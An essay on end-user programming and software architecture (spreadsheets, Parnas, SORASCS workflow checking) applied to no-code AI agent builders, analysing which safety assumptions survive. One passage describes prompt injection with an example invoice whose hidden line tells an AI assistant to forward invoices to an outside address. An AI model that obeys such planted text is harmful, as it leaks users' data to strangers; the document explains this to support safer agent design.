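# Assembling AI agents without programming: tools for non-experts and the safety properties they hide

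## Programming by non-programmers, software architecture and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions by calling other software. For example, it might search a mailbox, open three messages and write a reply. Until recently, building an agent took a programmer, but many tools now let people who do not program assemble one from ready-made parts. They pick a model, tick the services that the agent may use, add a package of instructions from a catalogue and describe the job in ordinary language. The tools show a short description of each part and hide how it works. Few people could use them otherwise, but the hidden details may include things that a user would want to know before trusting the agent with a mailbox, such as where a part sends the data it receives.

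People wanted to build software without programming long before language models existed. Researchers have studied since the 1980s how people without training in programming build spreadsheets, and software engineers have worked for even longer on what one part of a program should reveal to those who use it. Most of the vocabulary for describing agent-building tools comes from this work. So do some expectations about how such systems behave, which agents may not meet.

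### The spreadsheet as a program

End-user programming is the programming that people do when their job is something else, as when an accountant writes a spreadsheet. *A Small Matter of Programming* (Nardi, 1993) draws on interviews with eleven spreadsheet users and twenty-four users of computer-aided design software to explain who these people are and why some tools suit them. They are chemists, librarians, teachers and architects who often use a computer every day but don't want to become programmers. Nardi illustrates their attitude with the remark "I didn't have much time, so I did it the long way," where a programmer would have automated the task. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham et al., 2011) cites a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets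 and databases at work.

Nardi and Miller (1990) write in *The spreadsheet interface* that a beginner can get a spreadsheet working after learning two ideas: a cell is a variable, which holds a value, and a function relates some cells to others. For example, a teacher with eight marks in cells C1 to C8 can add them with the formula SUM(C1:C8). In a conventional programming language, the teacher would have to write a loop that visits each mark and name a counter and a running total. The spreadsheet also tracks which cells depend on which, so when the teacher corrects a mark, it immediately updates the total and every other cell that depends on that mark. Most of the people Nardi and Miller interviewed managed with fewer than ten functions.

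According to Nardi, this works because the functions match the user's task and the user doesn't have to learn anything else before using them. The built-in language of the text editor GNU Emacs also has ready-made commands for editing text and managing files, but only professional programmers took it up, because users have to learn the general-purpose language Lisp before they can use those commands.

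Ko and colleagues define end-user programming a little differently, as writing a program mainly for personal use, even if the writer is an experienced developer. They define it by purpose because purpose determines how much care the writer takes. Someone who writes a script for an afternoon's work rarely tests it the way a company tests a product. If a colleague then copies the script for another job, faults that never affected its writer can cause errors in the colleague's work.

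### Information hiding and the abstraction barrier

The teacher who types SUM does not know how the software goes through the cells, and does not need to. Professional programmers deliberately organize their work so that they do not need to know the inner workings of each other's code. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) makes the classic argument for this, based on a small example.

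The example is a program that prints an alphabetical index of titles, listing each title once for every word in it, with that word rotated to the front. "Birds of Peru" also appears as "of Peru Birds" and "Peru Birds of". Parnas divided the program into modules, the pieces that different programmers can write separately, in two ways. The usual way has separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing the titles. These modules all work directly on the same tables in memory, so each programmer has to know exactly how the tables store the characters. In the alternative, one module handles storage, and the others get characters from it by calling the function CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r.

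Both designs work, and after assembly they could be the same program. They differ in how much code has to be rewritten when a decision changes. If the programmers decide to stop packing four characters into each unit of memory, they have to change every module in the design that follows the steps, but only one in the other design, because no other module there depends on how the storage works.

Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the rest, and its interface, the part that others may use, reveals as little as possible about its workings. Parnas considered it a design error that the alternative design specified the order of the rotations, which nobody using the module needed to know. *A technique for software module specification with examples*, a companion paper of his, states that a specification should be precise and complete enough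 for others to write software that works with the module without any further information, and should contain no more than that requires.

In programming, an abstraction barrier separates what a description shows from the internals it hides. Where to put the barrier depends on who uses the description. Parnas expected shorter development, easier changes and programs that people can study one module at a time, all of which benefit those who write and maintain software. A description can be complete by that standard, in that everything connects and runs, and still omit something that matters to a person whose data passes through the software.

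### Components, connectors and styles

Information hiding addresses how to separate one piece of a system from the rest. Software architecture addresses how to arrange dozens of pieces. Garlan and Shaw (1994), in *An Introduction to Software Architecture*, treat a system as a graph. The nodes are components, which compute or store data, and the edges are connectors, which carry interactions between components, such as function calls, database queries, or streams of data.

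An architectural style is a fixed vocabulary of components and connectors with rules for combining them, such as a ban on loops in the graph. In the style that Garlan and Shaw call pipes and filters, each component is a filter that reads a stream of data, transforms it and passes it on. Filters may not share memory or depend on which other filters come before or after them. The Unix command line works this way. A user can send a list of names through a program that sorts it and then through one that drops the duplicates, even though their programmers never planned for the two to be used together. Any two filters can be connected if the first one's output is in a form the second can read. The rules limit the designer's freedom, but they let the designer understand the whole system by chaining together the behaviours of its parts.

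Architects also wanted to write such designs in a form that software could check, so they invented architecture description languages. Medvidovic and Taylor (2000) compared about a dozen in *A Classification and Comparison Framework for Software Architecture Description Languages*. They concluded that such a language must explicitly describe components, connectors and their overall configuration. It must at least include the components' interfaces, because otherwise the design is just boxes and lines with no definite meaning. Acme, a language for passing designs between the others, has seven core kinds of element. Designers record anything else about a component, such as its speed or security, in an open-ended list of properties. Medvidovic and Taylor objected that Acme offers no way to understand or classify those properties.

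Scientists had meanwhile started to assemble systems of this kind without calling it architecture. A scientific workflow is a chain of existing programs and data sources that carries out an analysis. In *What Ails End-User Composition*, Dwivedi, Herbsleb and Garlan (2017) interviewed users of several tools for building such workflows. With LONI Pipeline, brain researchers drag data sets and image-processing programs onto a diagram and link them. Taverna, which began in biology, lets users do much the same with web services. In *Foundations and Tools for End-User Architecting* (2012), Garlan, Dwivedi and colleagues had already proposed end-user architecting, which would give people like these the methods of software architects.

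A workflow builder depends on other people's work in a way that the teacher with the marks does not. Nardi and Miller welcomed reusable modules but had reservations about this dependence. Their interviewees liked being able to start a spreadsheet from nothing, and one described the spreadsheet as a "blank canvas". Nardi and Miller also doubted whether people who adapt somebody else's program ever really come to understand it.

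### Agents, tools, skills and prompt injection

Nardi's book opens with agents and presents them as the rival to end-user programming. Technologists around 1990 imagined computer assistants that would circulate a draft on request and report back once everybody had read it. Nardi thought these promises unrealistic, because following an ordinary conversation takes extensive knowledge of the situation, which computers lacked. Nardi also objected to the division of labour, in which programmers would create all the abilities and users would be left asking for appointments and library articles. Language models have since overcome the difficulty with conversation, and users can now assemble agents themselves, so agents and end-user programming have merged.

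Suppose a bookkeeper wants an agent to enter the week's invoices. The language model receives the bookkeeper's instructions as text, along with a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call. One tool might search mail for messages that contain given words. The model outputs a request to search for "invoice". Ordinary software around the model runs the search and appends the messages to the text the model has received so far. The model uses all of that text to produce its next request, perhaps to open an attachment, and then another to write a row into the accounts. The cycle continues until the model returns a final answer instead of a request. The model picks each step as it goes, with no sequence written in advance, and it picks tools largely by their names and the few sentences that describe them.

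Early agent applications each needed a separate adapter for every service. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common way to connect tools to agents. A service provider writes one program, called a server. When an agent application connects, the server returns a list of its tools with each one's name, written description and input format. The application then sends its calls in a standard format. If the maker of the bookkeeper's accounting software offers such a server, any agent application that supports the protocol can read and write the accounts.

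A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. The bookkeeper might install one for expense reports that explains which receipts need a signature and includes a script for converting currencies. Typically the software gives the model only the skill's name and a short summary at first, and loads the rest when a task seems to call for it. The instructions are then added to the same running text as everything else the model reads.

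That shared text also makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, their best-known weakness, in which an agent wrongly follows text in the data it reads as an instruction. For example, a stranger might send the bookkeeper an invoice with a line at the bottom telling any AI assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The bookkeeper wants the agent only to read the invoice, but the model receives the stranger's line and the bookkeeper's instructions as one stream of words and may act on either. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command.

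In software architecture terms, the model, tools, skills and mailbox are components, and the tool calls are connectors. Together with the permissions the user has granted, they make up the agent's pipeline.

### Four premises of the comparison

The vocabulary carries over easily enough. Whether the reasoning does is harder to say, because people's confidence in spreadsheets and workflows rests on assumptions that they seldom need to spell out. Four of them matter most for safety:

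1. From a component's description, users can learn all they need to know about it.
2. The user fixes the connections before the system runs.
3. Anyone can work out the properties of the whole from the declared properties of the parts.
4. Running the system reveals its faults.

The premise about descriptions suits a spreadsheet. SUM adds up the numbers in the cells the teacher names, has no access to anything else, and does nothing more that could surprise the teacher, although Ko and colleagues note that a new version of the spreadsheet software can change what existing formulas do. The premise fits components of scientific workflows less well. Garlan and colleagues point out that a program for processing brain images may have dozens of settings, and Ko and colleagues note that even professionals find it hard to tell beforehand whether a piece of ready-made code will suit the job. Still,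 a researcher who knows what an image-alignment program accepts and returns can usually use it without reading its code.

A formula names the cells it uses, so writing the formula fixes the connection. New marks will change the total, but SUM(C1:C8) reads the same eight cells until the teacher edits it. Conditions don't change this. IF(B12>100, B12, 100) returns the value of B12 if it exceeds 100 and returns 100 otherwise. It chooses between two values and, as Nardi observes, never passes control to another part of the sheet. Workflows can branch more freely, but their authors drew the branches. Some designers of architecture description languages formally required that components in the running system communicate only if the design connects them, and called this requirement communication integrity.

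When the descriptions are complete and the diagram is fixed, the properties of the whole can be calculated. If three steps of a workflow run one after another and take at most 2, 5 and 10 minutes, the workflow takes at most 17. The same approach works for correctness. Ko and colleagues describe an experimental spreadsheet in which users can attach an expected range to a cell, and the software carries the ranges forward through the formulas. In one example, a user declares that a Celsius temperature lies between 0 and 100, but the software calculates from the other cells that it could lie between 0 and 500. It circles the conflict so that the user can check the formulas before a wrong temperature appears. But Dwivedi and colleagues write that scientists find out whether a set of components fits together largely by trial and error, since few tools check this for them. So for workflows, the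 premise describes what is possible with good declarations more than what users ordinarily do.

Trial and error is tolerable in a spreadsheet because each trial is quick and does little harm, which is why the premise about running the system is appealing. Burnett and colleagues, in *Forms/3*, class spreadsheets as functional programming languages, which means that a formula computes a value from other values and does nothing else. Apart from a few functions, such as those for random numbers or the current time, the same inputs give the same result every time. A bad formula therefore produces a bad number on the screen, and the user can correct the formula before anybody acts on the result. The software rejects badly formed formulas. One of Nardi and Miller's interviewees, who built business plans for joint ventures, described repeatedly reaching what seemed to be the end, then looking over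 the result and noticing a forgotten variable.

Of the four, this premise is probably the shakiest even for spreadsheets. A wrong total looks just like a right one unless the user knows roughly what to expect. Ko and colleagues sum up end users' testing as "overconfident", and they mention a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition through an error in one formula. The error did not stop the spreadsheet from running, presumably many times. Most users are protected because they know their own field well enough to suspect a figure that is far off, and because they see the figure first.

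## Checking a workflow from declared properties, before AI agents

Spreadsheet users usually notice an error when a result looks wrong. This works less well for a workflow that runs for hours before it produces anything, or whose wrong results only a specialist would recognize. With end-user architecting, Garlan and colleagues wanted software to find such errors in the workflow's diagram before it runs. The software can do this only if someone has already written down the relevant facts about each component.

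### Five barriers

The proposal came out of work with communities that had plenty of software and a lot of trouble combining it. A workflow in these fields can have dozens of components running on several computers, and often takes weeks to develop and test. Garlan and colleagues named five barriers:

1. Excessive technical detail. Users have to know about file locations, data formats, scripting languages and parameters. Brain-imaging programs take between 5 and 25 parameters each, and one step of a typical script sets nine.
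2. Inappropriate computational models. An analyst thinks of the task as a chain of steps, but the platform that runs it expects a program that calls web services, copies variables and handles errors. Even an analysis with two steps needs an elaborate script in BPEL, a language for coordinating web services.
3. Inability to analyse compositions. Few tools can tell users in advance whether the components fit together or how long the workflow will take.
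4. Lack of support for reuse. Researchers want to repeat each other's analyses on new data, but scripts written for particular files and settings break easily.
5. Impoverished support for execution. Programmers can pause a program, inspect its intermediate results and recover from errors. People who run workflows have few such aids.

Hiding the parameters and scripts makes a workflow easier to draw, but it doesn't help the user check whether the workflow is right. It may make that harder, since a hidden setting could be wrong. Garlan and colleagues therefore wanted to keep some of the detail in a formal description that software can check and the user never has to read.

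### SORASCS, from the diagram to the running workflow

The main example is SORASCS (Service ORiented Architecture for Socio-Cultural Systems), a system for analysts who study how people and organizations are connected. An analyst studying the relief work after the 2010 Haiti earthquake might collect news reports, remove the headers, extract the names of people and places, build a network from them and calculate which organizations were most important. Programs for all of this already existed. AutoMap extracts networks from text, ORA analyses them, and Construct simulates "what if" scenarios about them. But analysts had to run each program by hand and keep track of the files passed between them.

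SORASCS gives analysts access to the programs through a web page where they draw workflows. Its repository has more than 100 data transformations, sorted into categories that analysts know from their field. In the lecture slides *End-User Architecting*, Garlan (2012) counted over 120 services and 10 standalone tools, and reported that the US intelligence community was using the system.

The group defined the architectural style for these workflows in Acme. The style has three kinds of element: data sources, transformers, and sinks, where the data ends up. Medvidovic and Taylor found that Acme's open-ended properties lack a definite meaning. A style can supply one, at least for one field, because it fixes which values a property may take and which rules use it. The group derived another style from this basic one for brain researchers, with its own components and rules.

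After the analyst draws a workflow, SORASCS checks it against the rules of the style. The workflow must not contain a cycle, a chain of connections that leads back to its start, because a step would then have to wait for its own output. It must not have loose ends, which are connectors that lead nowhere or inputs and outputs with nothing attached. And no component may send data to another that cannot use it. The software can find cycles and loose ends from the shape of the diagram alone. To find mismatched data, it also needs a declaration of what each component produces and accepts.

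Analysts can also ask for an estimate of the running time, a search for privacy problems in the flow of information, and a check on the order of the steps. The ordering check uses machine learning to compare the workflow with earlier ones that people built. Because it measures how common an order is, it might flag a correct but unusual workflow and miss a common mistake.

SORASCS then compiles the diagram into a BPEL script, runs steps in parallel where it can, and shows the analyst which step is running. The analyst can set breakpoints, run one step at a time and keep the intermediate data. The analyst can also start without a diagram and try operations on the data one after another. SORASCS records them and can turn the history into a workflow once the analyst likes the result. A finished workflow can go into the repository as a component. Other analysts can use it as a single box, or open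 it to see and edit the components inside.

### The email workflow

Garlan and colleagues describe one workflow that turns a user's email into a map of the user's contacts. A component called Mail Extractor logs in to the mail server and copies the messages into a text file. Filter Text and Delete remove irrelevant material, including common words such as "a" and "the". Generate Meta-Network builds a network of the people and concepts in the remaining text, and HotTopics reports the important keywords.

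The organization's rules require every service to log in with a token, but the workflow's Mail Extractor uses a password, so SORASCS colours it red when the analyst runs the security analysis. The rule is sensible because a password usually gives access to the whole account, while the owner can often limit a token to certain actions and cancel it without changing the password.

The check was possible because each service's description declares its authentication method. The software compares each declared method with the required one and ignores the connections between services. The result would be the same if the analyst rearranged the workflow, or if Mail Extractor were its only component.

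The check would also pass a mail reader that uses a token and then copies ten years of correspondence into a file the whole office can open. It would not detect that the finished network reveals a confidential source to whoever receives the report. Catching such problems would require descriptions that declare where each service stores and sends its data, and somebody would have to mark the email as sensitive. The privacy analysis in SORASCS presumably addressed some of this, but Garlan and colleagues mention only that it identifies potential privacy issues in information flows.

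The check also relies on the declaration being accurate. If the description of Mail Extractor had listed tokens while its code sent a password, nothing would have turned red. This was probably a small risk in SORASCS, where, according to Garlan, the research lab that built the platform also governed it, so a wrong declaration would most likely have been an oversight. The risk is larger in a repository that accepts components from strangers.

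### The brain-imaging workflow

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a series of three-dimensional images of the brain, from which researchers infer changes in activity. People move their heads in the scanner, so the same point in two successive images may lie in different parts of the brain. Researchers correct for this by aligning the images. They also apply temporal filters, which process the readings from each point across the series. If the images are not aligned, the filter combines readings from different parts of the brain.

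In Garlan and colleagues' example, the user has left out the alignment step. All the boxes are properly connected, and the workflow might well run to the end and deliver images. But the style for brain imaging requires alignment before temporal filtering, so the software marks the filter as an error. Unlike the result for the mail reader, this one depends on how the components are arranged. The check is most useful to novices, because they typically can't find a fault in a script by examining its output, Garlan and colleagues write, while experts often can.

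Velasco-Elizondo, Dwivedi and colleagues (2013), in *Resolving Data Mismatches in End-User Compositions*, show how to write such a rule. Every input and output declares one or more file formats and a structure, which is either "Aligned" or "NotAligned". Two connected components pass if the output of one and the input of the other share at least one format and have the same structure. This is slightly lenient, since a component that sometimes writes a format the next one doesn't accept would still pass. Component developers and experts in the field write these declarations once, so end users don't have to.

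Their software can also repair the workflow. Suppose a researcher connects a store of unaligned scans in DICOM format to a viewer that accepts only aligned images in NIfTI format. The scans must be both converted and aligned. The repository contains two programs that convert the format, dinifti and dcm2nii, and two that align images, flirt and fnirt, so there are four possible repairs. The software chooses among them by comparing the programs' declared distortion, accuracy and speed, weighted by how much the researcher cares about each. In the example, avoiding distortion has a weight of 0.5, accuracy 0.4 and speed 0.1.

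Using dcm2nii and then flirt scores a perfect 1.0. The other converter, dinifti, has only average speed, so using it with flirt scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Both repairs with fnirt score 0.45 because its description lists distortion (the paper misprints one of these scores as 0.25). With 50 converters to choose from, the software took less than 12 seconds to find a first valid repair. This could save a lot of work, since Velasco-Elizondo and colleagues cite findings that about 30% of the services in scientific workflows only convert data.

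The ranking depends on how well the labels describe each program. The program fnirt warps parts of an image locally to align it better, which distorts the image. But its description gives it the same accuracy as flirt, "Optimal", so the ranking doesn't reflect the reason a researcher might prefer fnirt. "Distortion" is also ambiguous. Velasco-Elizondo and colleagues suggest that future versions could define it in terms that matter to the field, such as whether a converter obscures tumours of a certain diameter. A simple yes or no for distortion doesn't show this, and it may matter much more in a diagnosis than in a study of healthy volunteers.

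The alignment check confirms only that the workflow contains an alignment step, so it would miss several kinds of fault. The output of flirt counts as aligned because flirt is a program for aligning images. The images would have the same label even if they were poorly aligned because the researcher chose a bad setting or the patient moved too much for the program to correct.

Later steps can also undo the work of earlier ones. According to a review of fMRI in surgery, *Resting-State vs. Task-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Neurosurgical Planning*, some orders of the cleaning steps reintroduce artifacts into the data. A rule checker could allow for this if every component declared which properties of the data it preserves. But experts would first have to know and agree on what a good workflow looks like. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* describes an exercise in which 70 research teams each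 used a different pipeline to answer the same nine yes-or-no questions from the same fMRI data. A style can include the rule about alignment because it is uncontroversial, but many other choices are disputed.

Some faults are statistical. In *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) comment on the finding that several common fMRI packages produced too many false positives, reporting effects where there were none. They point out that one widely used method of inference depends heavily on the resolution to which an earlier step resamples the images. So a setting in one component affects the reliability of a test in another, even when the formats match and the images are aligned. To catch this in the diagram, both components would have to declare the resolution, and somebody would need to know enough to write a rule about it.

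### Ozone and connections that users did not draw

In both examples the user drew the connections. Garlan and colleagues also studied the Ozone Widget Framework, where the user does not draw them. Intelligence analysts use it to arrange small web applications, called widgets, on a dashboard. One widget might show a map and another a chart of the same region. Widgets communicate by publish-subscribe, in which a widget publishes a message to a named channel and every widget subscribed to that channel receives it.

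Widget developers choose the channels and write them into the code, so an analyst who adds a widget to the dashboard may unknowingly connect it to several others. To find out which widgets exchange data, the analyst has to read the source code or experiment. Ozone also lets analysts restrict communication to certain pairs of widgets, but this can change the connections so much that the code no longer shows them reliably.

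Suppose a police analyst's dashboard has a widget with the addresses of informants, and the analyst adds a route planner from an outside company. If both widgets use a channel called "location", clicking on an informant could send the address to the route planner. Garlan and colleagues proposed to model the dashboard explicitly, with public and private channels as separate kinds of connector. Software could then show the analyst which widgets communicate with each other, and enforce a rule that widgets with private data must not pass it to untrusted ones. Applying that rule here would require declaring which channels each widget uses, which widget holds private data, and which one is untrusted. Without the last two declarations, the software could not distinguish this connection from an ordinary one between two widgets that handle locations.

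The group was still building these analyses in 2012, so Ozone is weaker evidence than SORASCS that the approach works. It does show that the assumption that users fix the connections was already doubtful before AI agents. The analyst chose the widgets, and other people's decisions determined how they were connected.

### What users of workflow tools wanted

The five barriers came from the group's experience with systems, most of which it had developed itself. To find out whether users of other people's tools had the same problems, Dwivedi and colleagues interviewed ten users of four tools, after a pilot interview with a user of a fifth. Three used Taverna, which connects web services, and two used LONI Pipeline, which connects brain-imaging programs. Two used Kepler, which is for scientific simulations and sometimes requires code. The other three used SimMan3G, which medical trainers use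 to program a manikin to simulate conditions such as an asthma attack. Half the interviewees were beginners, with less than a year's experience.

The interviews lasted about 35 minutes. Each interviewee opened a workflow they had built, described the problems they had had with it, and rated the importance of five issues from 1 (low) to 10 (high). The table gives the average ratings without the pilot. The averages for beginners and experts are calculated from the individual ratings in the paper.

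| Issue | All ten | Five beginners | Five experts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1–6 |
| Mismatch with the computational model | 4.85 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 2–10 |
| Support for reuse | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 2–9 |
| Support for execution | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 6–10 |
| Support for analysis | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 6–10 |

The low rating for technical detail surprised Dwivedi and colleagues, who had expected beginners in particular to want a less technical vocabulary. They concluded that tool makers do not need to "dumb down" the vocabulary if users can explore and learn it by trying things out.

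Ten people are too few for precise averages, and Dwivedi and colleagues caution that the ratings are "not absolute" and served mainly to help people express their preferences. The order is more convincing, because all ten interviewees rated both analysis and execution above technical detail. The pilot interviewee, a beginner, did not, giving technical detail a 6 and execution support a 4. Finer distinctions are much less convincing. Dwivedi and colleagues report that a mismatch with the computational model is not an issue for experts, yet the only rating of 10 for it came from a Kepler expert.

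The 2.5 is weak evidence that users don't need protection from technical detail, because the people interviewed were using tools that already hid much of it. Someone who drags a box onto a diagram in LONI Pipeline doesn't have to write the script behind it, and may rate technical detail as unimportant because the tool takes care of it. People who had found the tools too technical and given up were not interviewed. The scale is also unclear, since a low number could mean that the detail caused no trouble or that the user had no wish to see it.

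Kepler offers a partial test because it hides less. Its two users rated technical detail 1 and 2, which fits the idea that people can tolerate a fair amount of it. But the user who gave the 1 was a beginner who had trouble adding blocks of code and described having to trace signals by hand, and even read code, to find out what was happening. Perhaps this user saw that as a lack of analysis rather than too much detail.

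The interviewees mainly said they lacked insight into their workflows. A Taverna beginner found it harder "to understand what's going on" than to connect the components. Dwivedi and colleagues recommend more automatic analysis, so that beginners can find out what a borrowed workflow does and experts can adapt their own correctly. Borrowing was rare, though. Most people reused their own work and looked at other people's to learn from it, and experts were unsure whether to trust it.

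The interviewees also learned a great deal from trial runs. The medical trainers alternated between editing a scenario and playing it on the manikin to see what a change in the dose or the oxygen level would do. They could do this safely because a wrong dose doesn't harm a manikin. The high rating for execution support comes from people who could experiment this way, and may not carry over to systems whose trial runs have real consequences.

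The study supports a fairly modest conclusion about what to hide, namely that users of these tools tolerated technical terms and wanted more help seeing what their workflows did. It provides little evidence about safety because privacy and security were not among the five issues, although Garlan and colleagues had listed both among the qualities that matter in a workflow.

### Certification, incentives and the level of abstraction

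Garlan called SORASCS a great technical success, but government certification rules made widespread use impossible, and researchers were reluctant to provide the programs it depended on.

Certifying SORASCS is awkward because analysts can combine its more than 100 components in new ways every day, so inspectors have no single finished product to examine. Garlan and colleagues suggest running the workflows on infrastructure that the authorities have already approved, as the US military has for some purposes, so that only the parts on top need certifying. They also suggest that the software could refuse to run a workflow until it has passed the required analyses. They think these analyses can guarantee properties like security or privacy. But the guarantee would hold only if the declarations were true and the rules covered the danger in question, so the mail reader with a token and an unprotected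 output file would still pass.

Incentives affect the declarations too. *SORASCS* (Schmerl, Garlan and colleagues, 2011) had described the aim as a sustainable ecosystem, where outside developers keep supplying components. Many of these developers were academics who wanted professional credit for their work. Garlan and colleagues propose linking each result to the workflow that produced it, so that the makers of its components can be acknowledged. This would reward people for contributing a program that others use, but it would reward them less for the tedious job of describing the program accurately, and not at all for declaring a weakness that might put users off.

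Somebody also has to design the style, which is often difficult, as Garlan and colleagues found with SORASCS. Analysts sometimes wanted to interrupt a workflow, explore the data by hand and then continue, which a pure chain of transformations does not allow. The group had to add a new type of component and write software to support it. *End User Architecting* (Dwivedi, 2013) presents a framework that different fields can adapt, which should take less work than developing each tool from scratch.

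Garlan and colleagues also suspected that they had not hidden enough detail for some novices, who no longer needed to write scripts but still had to decide which components to combine and how. They considered adding a layer of menus or step-by-step forms that would build the workflow automatically, and they connected SORASCS to one such front end for a specialized kind of analysis. They also asked whether software could learn to compose workflows by observing experts, or could generate one from a description of the inputs and the desired result. Users of such a system might never see the workflow diagram, so colouring a box red would not be enough to warn them that temporal filtering came before alignment. The software would have to explain the problem to someone who did not know that the workflow contained either step.

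## Ways to assemble an agent without code

Garlan and colleagues wondered in 2012 whether software could generate a workflow from a description of the desired result. Some products now do roughly this for agents. Others let users draw the steps, demonstrate them in a browser, or add written instructions to an existing agent. These methods differ in how much the user decides before the agent runs. A spreadsheet user specifies every connection in advance, because each formula names the cells it uses. In an agent, the model can create connections as it works, since one forms whenever text from one tool influences a later tool call.

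### The mail-summary pipeline

A charity's grants team might have someone read the new messages in its shared mailbox every weekday morning, look up the organizations that sent them and email the team a short summary. An agent could do this with three tools: one to read the mailbox, one to search the web and one to send email.

Two of these tools return text that other people wrote, and that text can influence later calls to any of the three, which makes six possible connections. The job uses four of them. Messages supply names to search for and material for the summary, while web pages supply background for the summary and sometimes a reason to search again. In the other two, a message or a web page could lead the agent to open further messages. This might help when a message refers to an earlier one, but the team probably doesn't want a stranger's web page to influence which of its messages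 the agent opens.

The team could build this pipeline in four ways:

| Method | What the user supplies | What the software stores | What chooses the next step | What the user can inspect beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas | Steps, the connections between them, and settings | A graph | The graph between steps, the model within a step | The graph and the settings of each step |
| Description | An account of the job, with a choice of apps and permissions | Instructions, tools, permissions and a schedule | The model | The instructions and permissions |
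| Demonstration | One performance of the task in a browser | A graph of subtasks, with a written prompt for each | The graph between subtasks, the model within a subtask | The graph and the prompts |
| Skills | A package of instructions for an existing agent | The package, next to any others | The model, which also chooses whether to load the package | The text of the package |

### Drawing a graph on a canvas

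OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (6 October 2025) announced Agent Builder, a canvas on which developers and companies could drag boxes, called nodes, into place and connect them. The nodes listed in OpenAI's *Node reference* could run an agent, call an outside service, branch, loop, or stop and ask a person for approval. To add a branch, users had to write a condition in a small formula language, similar to an IF formula in a spreadsheet.

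The grants team could draw its pipeline as a row of six nodes:

1. A connection to the mailbox fetches the new messages.
2. An agent with no tools lists the organizations that sent them.
3. An agent that has only web search looks up each organization.
4. An agent with no tools writes the summary.
5. An approval node shows the draft to a member of the team.
6. A connection to the mail service sends the draft to the team's address, which the user has typed in.

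This drawing excludes the two unwanted connections. The workflow fetches the messages before any model has read anything, so neither a message nor a web page can affect which messages it fetches. None of the three agents can send mail, but they still make choices. For example, the agent that searches the web writes its own queries, which could contain more than a name if the previous agent passed on more than that.

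The canvas would also accept a much shorter drawing, with a single agent node that has all three tools and instructions to do the whole job. All six connections are then possible, and the model also fills in the recipient's address. The agent can use the tools in any order, so six calls allow 3⁶ = 729 sequences, not counting differences in what each call contains. A checker like the one in SORASCS could confirm from the long drawing that approval comes before sending, but the short drawing has no order to check. Someone who doesn't program may well think the short drawing is safer because there is less in it.

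Drawing a graph fixes the connections between nodes, and the user decides how much of the work happens inside a node. The *Agent Builder* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, reflects this split. It lists the design stage at autonomy level 1, where the user has full control, and the finished agents at around level 4, where the user mostly approves or disapproves.

OpenAI argued that developers need the canvas to see how a workflow works as it grows more complex. Its announcement quotes the finance company Ramp, which reported that the canvas kept its product, legal and engineering staff "on the same page" and shortened each round of revision by 70%. OpenAI chose the testimonial, so the number deserves little weight. The remark about legal staff is believable, though, because a lawyer doesn't have to read code to see in the long drawing that nothing leaves without approval.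 The drawing also stayed the same until somebody edited it. According to an OpenAI walkthrough, publishing a workflow saved a named version, and users could go back to earlier ones.

### The closure of Agent Builder

On 3 June 2026, less than eight months after launching Agent Builder, OpenAI announced that it would shut the tool down on 30 November, a date also listed in its *Deprecations*. It directed users to the Agents SDK, a library for programmers, or to ChatGPT Workspace Agents, which people build by describing the job. Only Workspace Agents are a realistic option for people who can't program.

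OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* tells users to export the workflow as TypeScript or Python code, paste it into ChatGPT and ask for help converting it into an agent. The guide warns that this doesn't convert the graph, and that workflows with "strong determinism at their core" may not migrate faithfully. It recommends reviewing the control flow, triggers, tools and permissions, then comparing a preview with the behaviour of the original. A user who chose the canvas to avoid code may not be able to read what they paste, and has to judge from trial runs whether the new agent does the same thing.

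The grants pipeline might lose its fixed order of steps in the new agent. On the canvas, the workflow could not search the web before fetching the messages, or go back to the mailbox afterwards. In the new agent, that order is a written instruction that the model will usually follow. The approval step should carry over better, because Workspace Agents by default ask before they change anything in an app, which includes sending an email. But the user has to set up the fixed recipient again as a separate rule.

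The closure of one product shows that the connections a user draws may last only as long as the tool that enforces them. It is weak evidence against canvases in general. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists Dify, Coze and n8n as other visual platforms for building agent workflows, and Microsoft has been expanding its own.

### Describing the job in plain language

OpenAI launched Workspace Agents on 22 April 2026. The user describes a job, and ChatGPT works out the steps, connects the tools and adds skills, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's tutorial *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (2026) uses a description of three short paragraphs to build an agent quite similar to the grants team's. The agent checks a calendar for customer meetings, collects notes on each customer, searches the web for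 company news and emails a summary.

The grants team might write:

> Every weekday at 8, read the new messages in our mailbox, look up the organizations that sent them, and email the team a one-page summary. Never reply to the senders.

ChatGPT drafts a plan for the user to review and then sets up the agent. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the user can then inspect and change settings that include the agent's instructions, apps and their permissions, skills, files, schedule and earlier versions. Colleagues with permission to chat with the agent can read its instructions and see its tools. None of these settings determines the order in which the agent uses its tools.

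OpenAI's *Workspace agents* (2026) explains that traditional workflows follow the same path every time unless somebody changes the logic, while agents are "more probabilistic" and adjust how they move through the work. The same guide says the builder turns a user's request into "a clear workflow with defined steps". A reader could easily assume that the agent cannot deviate from those steps, but they are only instructions to the model.

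A similar ambiguity affects "Never reply to the senders." According to the guide, users can add guardrails in the builder's chat, and the builder then modifies the agent's instructions. If the sentence ends up in those instructions, the model could still call the mail tool with a sender's address. The help page also describes action constraints, which restrict what an agent can ask an app to do, such as allowing email only to addresses at one domain. A constraint also starts as a sentence in the builder's chat, but the builder turns it into a rule for the user to review, and that rule limits the action regardless of the model's output. The user needs to check whether the sentence became an instruction or a constraint, because the two offer very different protection.

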